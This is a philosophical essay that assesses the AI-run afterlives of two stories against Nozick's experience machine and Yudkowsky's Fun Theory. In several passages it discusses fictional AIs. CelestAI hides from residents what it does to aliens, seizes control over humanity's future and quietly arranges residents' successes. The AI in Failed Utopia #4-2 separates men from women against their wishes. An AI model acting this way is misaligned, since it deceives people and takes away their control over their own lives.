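Nozick's first reason has little force against residents who do things for themselves. In the tank you never write the novel, and in 1989 Nozick added that you wouldn't really make choices there. Light Sparks has to learn his magic, which is useful only in Equestria, just as skill at chess is useful only in chess. Caroline likewise makes her canoe journey herself. If she had asked Prime Intellect to put her at the end of the journey, it would have been acting as a result machine and she would have achieved nothing. So Nozick's objection applies to only some of what people do in Cyberspace.

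Residents can also make a difference to somebody. If Light Sparks comforts Butterscotch after a bad day, he has helped a conscious being, which he could never do in a tank. If he hadn't, CelestAI would presumably have found another way to cheer her up. But doctors in a well-staffed hospital are similarly replaceable, and we don't usually think their work is an illusion.

Nozick's second reason is weaker still. Residents have to decide how to treat each other, and they can be kind or cruel. CelestAI could make a timid resident who agreed to it brave, but the transformation machine does the same, and Nozick's complaint was about getting into the tank afterwards. He would probably worry more about Hoppy Times, whose alteration is closer to Hindriks and Douven's pill, since his surroundings stay the same and only his enjoyment of them changes.

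Nozick's third reason is stronger. A scientist who wants to know how the universe works could study the odd geometry of a shard for a thousand years and learn only what CelestAI had decided. Prime Intellect's simulations also leave out some real physics. Both AIs could presumably teach her a great deal of real physics, and mathematics is the same everywhere, but she could no longer observe the universe herself. This will matter more to some people than to others. Many people already spend nearly all their time among buildings, screens and other people, and don't feel they are missing a deeper reality.

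Nozick raises the question of whether a world made of data is unreal, then sets it aside. That is reasonable for the tank, since a whole physical world carries on outside it, but harder to justify for Cyberspace, where everyone now lives. Nozick does consider a machine that gives everybody matching pieces of the same illusion, and finds it less objectionable but still objectionable. Unlike the users of that machine, though, Prime Intellect's residents know where they are. The remaining complaint is that Cyberspace consists of data instead of atoms, and it isn't obvious why anyone should care about that for its own sake.

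Ignorance is a bigger problem in the shards. CelestAI never tells a resident what it does to aliens if she would be appalled to know. She resembles Nozick's deceived man in one respect, since she wrongly thinks her happy life is harmless. But she is right that her friends like her. Even the created minds among them, whom CelestAI designed to feel as they do, aren't pretending.

David's romance with Butterscotch is most illusory before he uploads, when she still has no mind. In the shard she can love him back, but she remembers a courtship that took place before she was conscious.

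A created friend also can't replace a particular person. If a woman's sister refused to upload and died on Earth, CelestAI could make a pony exactly like her. The woman would then have a real friend, but her sister would still be dead. If CelestAI also let the woman believe that her sister had changed her mind and uploaded, Nozick's objection would apply in full.

### Residents who don't mind

Most residents would probably say that none of this bothers them, but De Brigard's results give us reason to be cautious about that answer. If half of a group would turn down a life in Monaco to stay in a world they had just learned was fake, we should expect people who have spent centuries in Cyberspace to want to stay even if it were only moderately good. For the same reason, our own reluctance to enter a shard is poor evidence that life in one is bad.

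CelestAI could also remove a resident's desire for contact with reality, if she agreed. Philosophers usually assume that the experience machine is a problem for hedonism but not for desire theories, since most people want to live in the real world and the machine frustrates that desire. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions this assumption, partly because some people do want to plug in, and a simple desire theory implies that the machine would be good for them. CelestAI can increase the number of such people. Nozick would not accept this as a solution, because he thinks that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. On his view, someone who no longer missed it would be worse off without knowing it.

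The unwritten ending to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace, is the closest either story comes to Nozick's machine. On that reading, Caroline spends the last chapter wrongly believing she is on Earth. If her children and grandchildren are conscious, she really has raised a family, but she is wrong about where she raised it and whether she can die. If Prime Intellect merely operates them, as CelestAI once operated Butterscotch, she has devoted her life to people who don't exist. She would feel exactly the same in both cases, so a hedonist has to say that her life has gone equally well either way.

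## Fun Theory on boredom, challenge and growth

Nozick's machine tests whether a happy life must also be real. But an entirely real life could still be dull, and critics of utopias have complained about dullness for much longer. George Orwell made this complaint in an essay for the weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943). The Orwell Foundation's *Essays and other works* lists it as "Can Socialists be Happy?"

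Orwell thinks every attempt to describe permanent happiness has failed. H. G. Wells imagined a future without war, poverty or disease. Orwell agrees that everyone wants to abolish those things, but doubts anyone wants to live in the garden suburb that replaces them, "infested by naked schoolmarms". He thinks the Christian heaven, as usually portrayed, would attract nobody. Dickens does better with the Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol*, who are convincingly happy at Christmas dinner because they so rarely have enough to eat. Orwell suspects we can imagine happiness only by contrast, and he compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

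Prime Intellect builds something close to that man's utopia. It cures toothache and every other disease, but has no view about what people should do next.

Yudkowsky's Fun Theory, a series of posts from December 2008 and January 2009, tries to say what people should do after their wishes have been granted. He wanted to answer Orwell and also opponents of life extension, who often argue that very long lives would be boring. According to *Fun Theory*, a LessWrong wiki page by lincolnquirk and Multicore, the posts also reply to people who say that God permits evil for our own good. If we can describe a world that would be better than ours even at making people self-reliant, it is hard to defend our world's evils by saying that they build character.

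Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) is a summary for writers who want to invent a *eutopia*, a future that really is good to live in. He recommends imagining an ordinary day in the life of someone who has lived there for a while. "You'll never have to work again" is wonderful news for an exhausted peasant, but two months later he may have nothing to do.

Yudkowsky had a more modest aim in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which was to show that at least one acceptable kind of fun never runs out. He proposed emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of new problems. He saw no loss in giving up emotions that depend on personal danger, since life doesn't become less meaningful if you are never afraid of snakes, but Caroline would disagree. He also told authors that they still couldn't write enjoyable stories about such a future, because readers' emotions are adapted to a hostile world.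 Seven years later, however, he gave them 31 pieces of advice on how to do it.

### Work worth doing

*High Challenge* (2008) begins with the forecast that machines will one day do all the work. People will presumably play computer games to avoid boredom. But games take effort, so somebody will write a program to get players past the hard parts, and then it would be simpler to make the games easy from the start. Eventually the player will just look forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

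Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to treat all effort as undesirable. A computer game is artificial work, and people pay for it. So he would rather talk about replacing low-quality work with better work than about abolishing work. A goal that can give meaning to a very long life has to be good to pursue, not just good to have achieved. In his terms, we should value "4D states" (whole stretches of time) and not only "3D states" (how things stand at one moment).

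One commenter objects that the present state of the world already includes everyone's memories, so its history adds nothing. That would make a false memory of climbing a mountain as good as having climbed it, which most people who refuse Nozick's experience machine would deny.

Some goals are just good to have achieved. Suppose you have spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and an alien offers you one for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says you should take it, because the suffering of even one patient matters more than any fun you were having. Prime Intellect did for Caroline what the alien does here, and Fun Theory firmly supports that act.

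When the pursuit itself matters, Yudkowsky requires true effort, a true victory and someone conscious to experience them. In a race, the other runners have to be real and you have to be able to lose. Physics can already determine the result, as long as no outside intelligence has chosen you as the winner.

Caroline's sea journey passes this test easily. She takes inventory of the wrecked ship while her sunburn heals, and expects the work ahead to take years. She has to carry every piece of the boat through the wreck and assemble it at a crack that opens onto the sea. Nobody has decided in advance that she will succeed. Cyberspace therefore allows high challenge, but residents have to find it themselves or visit someone like Lawrence who has designed some, and many apparently go to parties instead.

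Light Sparks certainly tries when he learns magic in his shard, but it is harder to say whether he wins a true victory. CelestAI chooses his difficulties and knows him well enough to predict which ones he will overcome. A good teacher also chooses exercises that a student can manage, but often predicts wrongly. The more accurately CelestAI predicts him, the more choosing his lessons amounts to choosing whether he succeeds.

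A smaller worry is that CelestAI's points and badges may resemble wireheading. A commenter who had played the online game *World of Warcraft* for just over a thousand hours said that its steady trickle of points and gold seemed akin to wireheading. CelestAI does, though, award more points for an epiphany than for sex.

### Peer's table legs

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* that he finds "utterly horrifying". Peer, who lives in a computer, has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. A program called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. Earlier passions led him to study the brain for sixty-seven years, write more than three hundred comic operas and prove new results in group theory. Yudkowsky is bothered that Peer's latest table leg taught him nothing he hadn't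 learned from the previous 162,328.

Yudkowsky measures novelty by what there is to learn. Your first Rubik's Cube can teach you deep ideas, for example that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place. The second Cube teaches you less, and even a four-dimensional one probably wouldn't teach you as much as the first. Learning therefore uses up fun, and it does so faster for clever people.

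Problems are fun when they are neither trivial nor impossible. Staying stupid wouldn't preserve the fun, since a chimpanzee can't even start on a Rubik's Cube. As a mind improves, some old problems become too easy, while others that used to be impossible become merely very hard. Yudkowsky thinks the mind gains more fun problems than it loses. Suppose a mind of size *N* can represent about 2ᴺ problems, but only *N*² of them are fun. Doubling the mind's size would still quadruple the number of fun problems. He expects people to move up to the next level long before they run out of fun problems at their current one.

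Yudkowsky also finds some evidence that the supply never ends in the *Busy Beaver* numbers. Each is the largest number of steps that a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops, excluding machines that run for ever. For one to four states the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five it is 47,176,870, which was a conjecture when Yudkowsky wrote but which mathematicians have since proved. No single program can produce the whole series, because we could use it to work out which machines ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that in general. So each larger machine may hold something that we couldn't have worked out from the smaller ones.

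Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and he admits that a reader may not want to spend eternity on it. One commenter can't see how solving another irrelevant mathematical problem is any better than making another table leg. The theorem provides an endless supply of new facts, but it leaves a serious gap because an immortal needs new facts she can care about, and Gorman doubted that anyone could count on those.

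What a mind can enjoy also depends on what kind of mind it is. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) ask which non-boring activities are open to different types of mind. In a shard, CelestAI decides which activities these are for each created mind when it designs that mind.

Peer has no complaints about carving table legs, which he finds engrossing, and several commenters take his side. One asks whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve at least four, to make a table. Another is more horrified by the idea of proving theorems forever when they don't make life any easier. A third points out that Peer hasn't run out of harder things to do, since the exoself chooses at random and happened to choose table legs this time. In Egan's passage, the next change is already overdue.

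Yudkowsky answers that if you are going to rewire yourself to love table legs, you might as well rewire yourself to love noughts and crosses, or to lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms. In *High Challenge* he says that he doesn't want to become a happy blob. That is a good reason for him not to become one, but it gives Peer no reason to stop. On most desire theories, Peer's life is going well. If people altered to enjoy repetition are worse off, it must be by some standard other than their own.

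In another episode from Egan's novel, as a commenter on *High Challenge* recalls it, Peer builds an experience that leads him back to exactly the state of mind he started in. He realizes that he could repeat the loop forever or go through it once and shut down permanently, and that he would lose nothing by shutting down. A hedonist should disagree, because each repetition adds pleasure. But anyone who agrees with Peer thinks that pure repetition adds nothing, and should wonder how much making another table leg adds.

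Cyberspace offers plenty of novelty, because its fourteen trillion people can make new things for each other. Prime Intellect's reluctance to alter people's brains protects most of them from ending up like Peer. It presumably also keeps them at about the intelligence they had before the Change, so they can't move up to harder kinds of fun as Yudkowsky hopes. This may not matter much yet, after only six centuries.

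CelestAI will make people more intelligent if that is what they need, so the shards do better here. But it also serves people who want the opposite. Hoppy Times's endless drinking and sex are much closer to Peer's workshop than to the Rubik's Cube.

### Wind on the face

*Sensual Experience* (2008) argues that life should engage people's senses and bodies as well as their intellects. Yudkowsky compares running from a tiger in a computer game with running from one on the savanna. He objects that today's games use much less of the player's brain. The player presses the "W" key without feeling the sun, the grass and the strain in his legs, as a runner on the savanna would. Yudkowsky doesn't object to the simulation itself, since he considers a computer as real as a tiger.

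Yudkowsky has the same complaint about programming, which he loves. He finds getting a program to work on the twelfth attempt as thrilling as anything else, but there is "no wind on my face". One remedy is to live in surroundings more like those we evolved in. The other is to give people new senses, and new brain areas to go with them, so that writing code could be as vivid as riding a motorcycle.

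He warns against doing this casually, because a strong sensation can make almost anything absorbing. Taste once helped our ancestors choose food, and manufacturers now use it to sell potato crisps. He guesses that some people have eaten 162,329 of them, or about six a day for seventy-five years.

Both worlds do very well on this criterion. Caroline gets hungry and sunburnt, and Prime Intellect will turn people into animals if they ask. Its simulations leave out a few physical details, but very few people would miss them. In the shards, Síofra regains the sense of smell she lost as a child. Light Sparks has to learn to control a new organ, his horn, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky has in mind. Living as a pony is also much more physical than office work, which readers who find it silly may overlook.

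### How long could life keep getting better?

People tend to adapt to both good and bad fortune, which psychologists call the *hedonic treadmill*. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky describes early studies in which lottery winners, after a few months or years, were not significantly happier than the average person. People with severed spinal cords also adjusted more than they had expected, though after six months they were still about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison groups. Yudkowsky asks whether a life could improve fast enough, for long enough, to outpace this adaptation.

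He begins with a calculation that is mostly a joke. If an orgasm releases a microgram of chemicals in the brain, and your best one each year must be 10% better than the last, the chemicals would collapse into a black hole in less than 1,200 years. A brain that stored pleasure as a digital number could avoid this by storing bigger numbers. But nobody knows whether a bigger number would feel better, and one commenter thought the whole idea was close to wireheading.

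In the more serious version, the value of a life is proportional to the cube of the brain's size. For that value to rise by 2% a year, the brain has to grow by about 0.66% a year, which makes it ten times larger roughly every 350 years. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the brain can grow tenfold at most about 80 times, which gives a maximum lifespan of about 28,000 years.

Even this is too generous, because it starts with a brain made of a single atom. A human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves room for 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years. Nobody could collect the atoms in that time either, because even light takes longer than 19,000 years to cross our galaxy.

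People could last far longer if they were content to grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Yudkowsky thinks they might then live until the end of the universe, and every couple could have two children. Steadily growing minds in a steadily growing population need resources in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while the space within reach grows with the cube of that time. A commenter adds that, as physicists now understand gravity, the information that fits into a sphere grows only with the square of its radius, so capacity would only just keep pace with need.

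Much depends on whether people need their lives to improve by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to think they might. We tend to notice proportional differences, not absolute ones, and larger minds would form larger memories, which need more room. Another commenter would be satisfied with a life that went up and down at random if the swings were big enough, and doesn't need them to keep growing because "my memory sucks". Such a life is much like the Cratchits' Christmas and requires no extra atoms.

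Changing people's minds might also make the growth unnecessary. Studies of twins suggest that people tend to drift back to a level of happiness that depends largely on their genes. Yudkowsky usually prefers changing people's surroundings to changing their minds, but if nothing in their surroundings can make a lasting difference, he would delete this set level "without a qualm". Yet earlier in the same post he hesitates to delete the treadmill, partly because doing so would come close to tampering with boredom. The treadmill brings people back to the set level, so it is hard to see how he could delete one and leave the other alone. One commenter wants to keep a low set level because it drives them to create things.

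If Caroline's life had improved by 2% a year since the Change, it would now be about 119,000 times as good as it was at the start, and on the cubic assumption her brain would be 49 times its original size. Nothing like this happens to anyone in Cyberspace. Residents can become more skilled, and Caroline does, but her life mostly hasn't improved. Nothing in Prime Intellect's instructions requires residents' lives to keep improving.

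CelestAI lets minds grow, but they can't keep growing at 2% a year throughout the story. Over a hundred million years, even a resident who had the entire observable universe to herself could improve by less than 0.0004% a year. These figures also weaken the excuse for consuming other people's planets, because ten times as much matter would give residents who insist on 2% only another 350 years.

### Why keep boredom?

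Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as one of the three human qualities he would least like the future to lose, even though getting rid of boredom seems natural if it threatens a long life.

He doesn't want people to be bored by everything that repeats. Breathing repeats, and so does learning from evidence, but it would be a mistake to get tired of learning from evidence and decide to believe whatever you read online. He thinks we should look for novelty in what lies between the simplest processes that keep us going and the most general ones that make us who we are. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever falls in that range, so it should bore us even if the colours change slightly each time.

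Yudkowsky describes a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because each one looks different, until it gains access to its own program and sees the same few steps running over and over. He has a small fear that understanding intelligence would leave him bored in the same way, but he points out that a mind able to edit itself could choose not to find its own workings boring.

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent machine can do without anything like boredom, even though any agent has to divide its time between *exploring* new options and *exploiting* the best one it has found. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and has a million years to make them. Its first year of research doubles its output, and each later year adds half as much as the year before. After about twenty years, research is no longer worth the lost production. The AI then makes paperclips in exactly the same way for the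 remaining 999,980 years, without ever wanting a change.

Evolution made humans enjoy novelty for its own sake. Our ancestors did better when they explored, and we now want to explore even when it gains us nothing. Aliens who had evolved differently might find the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and replay it forever.

So we can't rely on a superintelligent AI to value novelty just because it is intelligent. But CelestAI has to provide novelty if its residents value it, even if CelestAI itself never gets bored. A machine whose designers left novelty out of its goal would have no such reason to provide it.

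People in Cyberspace still get bored. Williams writes that Caroline has long found being the thirty-seventh oldest human more of a bore than an accomplishment. On Yudkowsky's view, this counts in Cyberspace's favour, although the wireheads have escaped boredom in the way he fears. CelestAI, by contrast, will remove boredom from residents who agree, so we can't tell whether they stay interested because their lives are interesting or because they can no longer get bored.

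The economist Robin Hanson asked in the first comment whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He observed that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. When they do want something new, such as a car or a promotion, they often want it for the status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Another commenter distinguished people who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times from people who need the latest *Final Fantasy*. Since the second group will use far more energy, the commenter suggested splitting the energy equally, so that the *Mario Kart* players can enjoy themselves for longer.

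Defenders replied that even people in a comfortable routine have new experiences from year to year, and would find real video-game repetition unbearable. That seems true, but it supports a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Nearly everyone wants some variety, but it doesn't follow that nearly everyone wants a steady supply of new insights. Someone who eats strawberries every summer may enjoy them just as much each time. In 2012 another LessWrong member answered the laws with *Local Ordinances of Fun*. A reader of both posts said he had learned as much about fun from one as from the other, as we would expect if each author had described a real but partial set of tastes.

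This objection supports CelestAI's approach, because a single standard of novelty would be too demanding for some people and too dull for others. CelestAI can offer bowling to the people who want it.

### Good games and good lives

The table applies Yudkowsky's criteria to ordinary residents and leaves out the wireheads.

| Criterion | Cyberspace | The shards |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Available, but residents must find or arrange it | Fitted to each resident, though CelestAI may in effect choose who wins |
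| Novelty | Plenty for now, at a human level of intelligence | Can grow with the resident's mind, but some choose repetition |
| Use of the senses | Very good | Very good, with new organs to learn |
| Steady improvement | Little sign of it | Possible, but much slower than 2% a year in the long run |
| Boredom kept | Yes | Only for those who don't agree to lose it |

The shards do better on challenge, novelty and improvement, but Cyberspace interferes less with people's boredom, and its residents' victories are more clearly their own.

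These criteria could all be used to rate a computer game. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* (2018) applies Yudkowsky's laws to games and argues that they are highly relevant to what went wrong when *World of Warcraft* cut out the tedious parts of the older game *EverQuest*. If the criteria work this well for games, they may describe only how to keep people entertained.

None of the five criteria in the table requires a reason outside the activity itself, like the one Caroline had for her canoe journey. A resident could satisfy them all by solving ever harder puzzles alone for a million years. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger in *31 Laws of Fun*, where he says that playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story. He also wants people to care about things outside themselves, such as their friends or the truth, but these requirements come from other posts.

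A former player who commented on *High Challenge* noted that finding a much more efficient way to do something is called invention in the real world but cheating in a game, where the developers change the rules to stop you. Lawrence is fairly lenient about this, since he still receives Caroline when she arrives by canoe. Light Sparks could invent a kind of magic that nobody in Equestria has seen before, but he would find it much harder to invent one that CelestAI hadn't expected.

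## Fun Theory on control, other people and pain

An AI that knows you well enough can arrange your success for you, but Yudkowsky thinks this would spoil that success. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he asks how a very powerful being could help people and still leave them in charge of their own lives. He wants to protect what he calls *living by your own strength*, which means seeing roughly how your choices lead to results and using that knowledge to get more of what you want.

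Human helpers rarely threaten people's control over their own lives, because they can't predict or arrange enough. Even so, some children of the very rich never become strong, because a trust fund of a hundred million dollars removes most of their reasons to try. A superintelligent helper could have this effect on everyone if people knew it would always rescue them. Unlike a parent, it could also help so precisely that the result no longer depends on what the person does.

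Suppose an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own. It wants you to have at least a million, so it hands you $250 and you earn the rest. You might say that you made 99.975% of the money yourself. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too, and handed you the whole million. Compare an AI that gives you a million dollars however hard you work:

| The AI's policy | You do nothing | You work as usual |
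|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The AI that gives a flat gift is far more generous, yet it leaves more up to you, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. Under the top-up policy, working doesn't make you richer unless you can earn more than a million dollars.

Yudkowsky admits that this is a strange thing to care about. If the AI gave you the flat million only because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, he would object again, even though the AI would have done the same thing. A commenter offers an explanation, suggesting that what matters is how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less hard. The objection holds even if physics fixes your future, because you are part of physics and your decision can be how physics determines the outcome. It is different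 if another agent looks through the possible outcomes first and picks one.

Yudkowsky's suggested remedy comes from law. Courts usually follow earlier decisions, and the standard rationale is that people can plan their lives only if they can predict how courts will rule. An AI could likewise give people a world with better rules than ours and then leave the rules alone. People could treat those rules as they treat gravity, which they learn about in order to build aeroplanes that fly, rather than praying to it. He offers this as a lower bound, so any other way of helping people should be at least as good.

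One commenter doubts that the rules we want could be as simple as gravity. If they are complicated enough, only something intelligent can apply them, and we would be living under an alien mind after all, though a friendly one. Yudkowsky replies that judges also reason in very complicated ways, but other people can predict them by thinking in the same ways. That works because judges are human, so an AI would have to behave as if it were human for people to predict it that way.

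Prime Intellect comes fairly close to this ideal. Its rules about injury and consent apply to everyone, and Caroline knows them well enough to plan around them for centuries. It answers prayers but has no plan for how anybody's life should turn out. CelestAI is more like the AI with the $250. If Light Sparks had practised his magic half as hard, CelestAI could have adjusted his lessons so he learned just as quickly.

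CelestAI has to satisfy its residents' values, and that should include a resident's wish to steer her own life. Yudkowsky insists that people may want real control and not just the feeling of it. But the resident could not check whether CelestAI had really stopped adjusting things.

### Offers people would be better off without

An AI that lets people choose for themselves can still harm them through the options it offers. Yudkowsky discusses this in two posts from December 2008, *Harmful Options* and *Devil's Offers*. Extra options can hurt people, though they never hurt a perfectly rational agent, which can always decline them. People feel losses more keenly than gains, so someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may enjoy it less than one picked from a menu of two, having passed up thirteen desserts instead of one.

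Resisting temptation also takes effort. A video game that always showed an easy route would probably be less fun, even for players who never took it. Yudkowsky imagines a devil who makes someone miserable just by following them around with offers they always refuse.

CelestAI does much the same to the people who stay on Earth. Suppose it invites a man to upload every day, he has a 99.99% chance of refusing each time, and he can't undo the upload once he agrees. If the days are independent, he has only about a one in three chance of still being on Earth after thirty years, even though he wanted to stay on almost any given day.

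*Devil's Offers* uses an example from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. A father warns his son that people in their society will indulge any vice he has and then watch him destroy himself, because free people may harm themselves if they harm nobody else. Yudkowsky thinks life would require constant vigilance and not be much fun if one lapse could leave you permanently addicted or lead you to make a ruinous edit to your own brain. He also doubts that a superintelligence helps people by offering them dangerous temptations they would never have encountered on their own.

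Yudkowsky's argument explains what is wrong with wireheading in Cyberspace better than the complaint that life there has no stakes. In one respect, residents have too much at stake, because they must avoid the same irreversible mistake for ever. Prime Intellect's time limits on Contracts are the kind of safeguard his argument supports.

But a temptation can't be objectionable just because people would never have met it on their own. A dying patient would never have met CelestAI's offer of uploading on her own either, and it may be the best offer anyone has ever made her. It seems to matter more whether people can reverse the choice and whether the AI keeps repeating the offer. An AI could mention wireheading once, require a long wait, and never raise it again. The AI or its designer would still have to decide which offers need these limits, which would give them a good deal of power over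 what people choose.

### Who gets to be the main character

The Culture, the setting of Iain M. Banks's best-known science fiction novels, is a rich and mostly happy society about eleven thousand years old. Its people have glands that release drugs on demand, and they live in perfect health for around four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run their ships and habitats. Yudkowsky calls Banks the author to beat, but argues in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that the Minds leave the humans with nothing important to do.

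Yudkowsky compares the Culture to Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help fight the White Witch, but the lion Aslan is the one who defeats her, and he could have led the army without them. The Minds are in Aslan's position. According to Banks, the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, so its people do good works among less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky points out that a Mind could do these works better and faster, and that relieving suffering can't give life a lasting purpose because eventually there is no one left to help.

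Many of his readers look forward to superhuman minds, and he expects them to take this as a betrayal. He objects to having such minds on the same playing field as humans. He isn't saying that nobody should ever build a Mind, or that people can't bear the thought of anything greater than themselves. He already believes that the universe contains vast numbers of more impressive minds, and this doesn't trouble him. He asks whether readers wouldn't prefer to have the Culture's health and wealth without the Minds.

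That is a big assumption, and an imaginary opponent in the post objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds are then a drawback to accept for the sake of the wealth. He proposes that the first superintelligence not be conscious, if possible, so that it isn't a new character. People could then become more intelligent at a pace that suits them and decide for themselves what to do with the galaxy.

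One commenter thinks this only shifts the problem, because among six billion people at least one will want to become a Mind immediately, and the rest will then be side characters to a former human. Another argues that humans need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. A reader called conscious bob, who defends the Culture, says people leave and join it all the time, so nobody has to live overshadowed by a Mind.

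*The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a 2025 essay, agrees with Yudkowsky and goes further. It compares the humans to pets and argues that even the secret service that employs some of them is a sham, because the Minds could build better agents.

Most people are already side characters, in that they don't run countries or make great discoveries, and many have good lives anyway. Good chess players still enjoy chess although computers play it far better, because they mainly play other people. This suggests that Yudkowsky is right that it matters who shares the playing field, but also that a society could keep its Minds and find other fields for its people.

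The complaint is harder to dismiss when it concerns humanity as a whole, because a species that no longer has any say in its own future has lost something, even if most of its members never used their say. In *Friendship is Optimal*, humanity loses all say. CelestAI decides what happens to every galaxy it reaches, and residents often don't know it is deciding. Prime Intellect also took over without asking, but two humans, Caroline and Lawrence, settle the fate of Cyberspace in the end, which makes them main characters at the expense of everyone else.

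### Too many people to matter to

Other humans can overshadow us as well. In *Dunbar's Function*, from the same series, Yudkowsky cites anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others. Hunter-gatherer bands were often smaller. We now live among billions, and he thinks this harms us emotionally. We compare ourselves with the most beautiful and successful people on the planet, we have almost no influence over politics, and few of us will ever be the best at anything. He hopes more intelligent people could keep track of more relationships, so that humanity might one day become a single community.

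Cyberspace makes the problem much worse. Its fourteen trillion people could form about 93 billion groups of 150, and in a population that large almost everybody is outdone by someone. Caroline avoids this by being the best at something few people want to do.

Shards solve the problem, but they do it by dividing people up. A resident can live among a few dozen ponies who all know her and be the best baker any of them has ever met. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), nearly four years before Iceman's story, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like humanity to stay together and not yet splinter into "separate shards of diversity". He added that he couldn't quite argue that this wish should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

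*Interpersonal Entanglement* is mostly about love. The idea Yudkowsky criticizes comes from an online chat, where someone said that living in a volcano lair with *catgirls* would greatly improve most people's standard of living. He uses "catgirl" to mean a made-to-order romantic partner who isn't conscious. He thinks any grand vision of the future should be at least as much fun as the volcano lair, and that surprisingly many aren't. When a friend said he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls, Yudkowsky told him he would get bored. The friend said he would edit his brain to prevent that, but two years later he had changed his mind.

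Yudkowsky objects that romance is about the most complicated thing people do. They have to understand another mind, and sympathy makes them share its joys and hurts. If people got the pleasure of romance from something without a mind, human life would be much simpler, and he fears that removing even one major value like this could make life sterile.

He concedes that the catgirls address a real problem. Evolution didn't design men and women to make each other happy, and on average they want different things. He can imagine the sexes living apart, each with its own ideal partners, but this strikes him as rather sad. He would prefer a few small changes to people's desires and behaviour. He bets that these could remove 90% of the needless frustration for much of the population, while people still loved partners who weren't tailored to them.

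One commenter objects that Yudkowsky is picturing catgirls who are too easy. A chess program can be a hard opponent without being conscious, and an artificial partner could be just as demanding. This is a fair answer to the claim that such a romance must be simple, but it doesn't answer the point about sympathy, since there would be nobody to sympathize with. Another commenter suspects that involuntary celibacy may be worse than a partner without a mind. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the species, and lonely people could reasonably ask why they should stay lonely to keep human life complex.

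Residents of Cyberspace don't need one another for food or shelter, but they do need one another for anything that requires a particular person's consent, and nobody designed the people they meet to suit them. A resident of a shard who loves a created mind has a real partner to care about, but misses the experience Yudkowsky most wants to keep, which is loving someone who wasn't made for them.

### Failed Utopia #4-2

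The day after he posted *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky put much the same worry into a short story, *Failed Utopia #4-2*. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with a younger body and a fingertip he had lost years ago. The most beautiful woman he has ever seen is there with him, crying. A withered figure appears and explains it is an AI. Its maker wanted people to be happy, thinking this wish contained all the others, and gave it 107 precautions. Among other things, it mustn't lie, arrange people's lives like flowers or tamper with their minds.

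The AI has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it won't do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal partners for both. The woman in the cell is a *verthandi*, a partner made for men, and she is five minutes old. Stephen's wife Helen and their daughter Lisa are healthy and will have long, happy lives, but he won't be able to travel to them for decades, and the AI predicts that Helen won't stay faithful.

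Stephen tells the AI to die. It says that 89.8% of humanity has now asked for this, and one of the precautions requires it to stop at 90%. Moments later it is gone. Stephen, still on Mars, whispers his wife's name and vomits on the grass.

Yudkowsky meant this to be a bad outcome, though far better than extinction. The AI wants Stephen to be happy, even against his will. It understands exactly why he objects and could predict everything he will say, but nobody programmed it to care.

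Many commenters liked Stephen's world. Wegrzanowski called it an "epic improvement" on the present and asked whether it had really failed. Robin Hanson asked what Stephen would think a year or a decade later. Another commenter suggested the word "mehtopia" for a world much better than ours but much worse than it could be. Yudkowsky was taken aback and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected some of them were being contrary. But he said he would probably press a button to swap our world for Stephen's, because people are dying now and Stephen's world would have more time to build a better AI. Years later, *My favorite depiction of utopia* lists the story, along with *Friendship is Optimal*, among depictions of utopian or nearly utopian worlds.

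Several commenters noticed that readers were again making different comparisons. The story's defenders compared it with the average life on Earth, or with an AI that kills everyone, while Yudkowsky compared it with the best future he could imagine.

The story also does very well by his own standards of control. The AI gives people bodies that don't age and air that prevents lethal violence, and then it dies. People on Mars have to rebuild science and technology without its help. That is close to the gift of better rules in *Free to Optimize*, apart from the way the AI delivers it. The horror comes almost entirely from the separation of men from women, and one defender of the story adds that the men have a noble quest, to reach the other half of humanity.

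A reader signing as Z. M. Davis thought the worst part was that the quest would fail, because by the time anyone could build a spaceship, they would be too happy to want their old partners back. Davis was frightened enough to donate twenty dollars to Yudkowsky's institute. Others doubted that people would forget so easily. One expected to miss their father for decades and didn't see how an ideal partner would change that.

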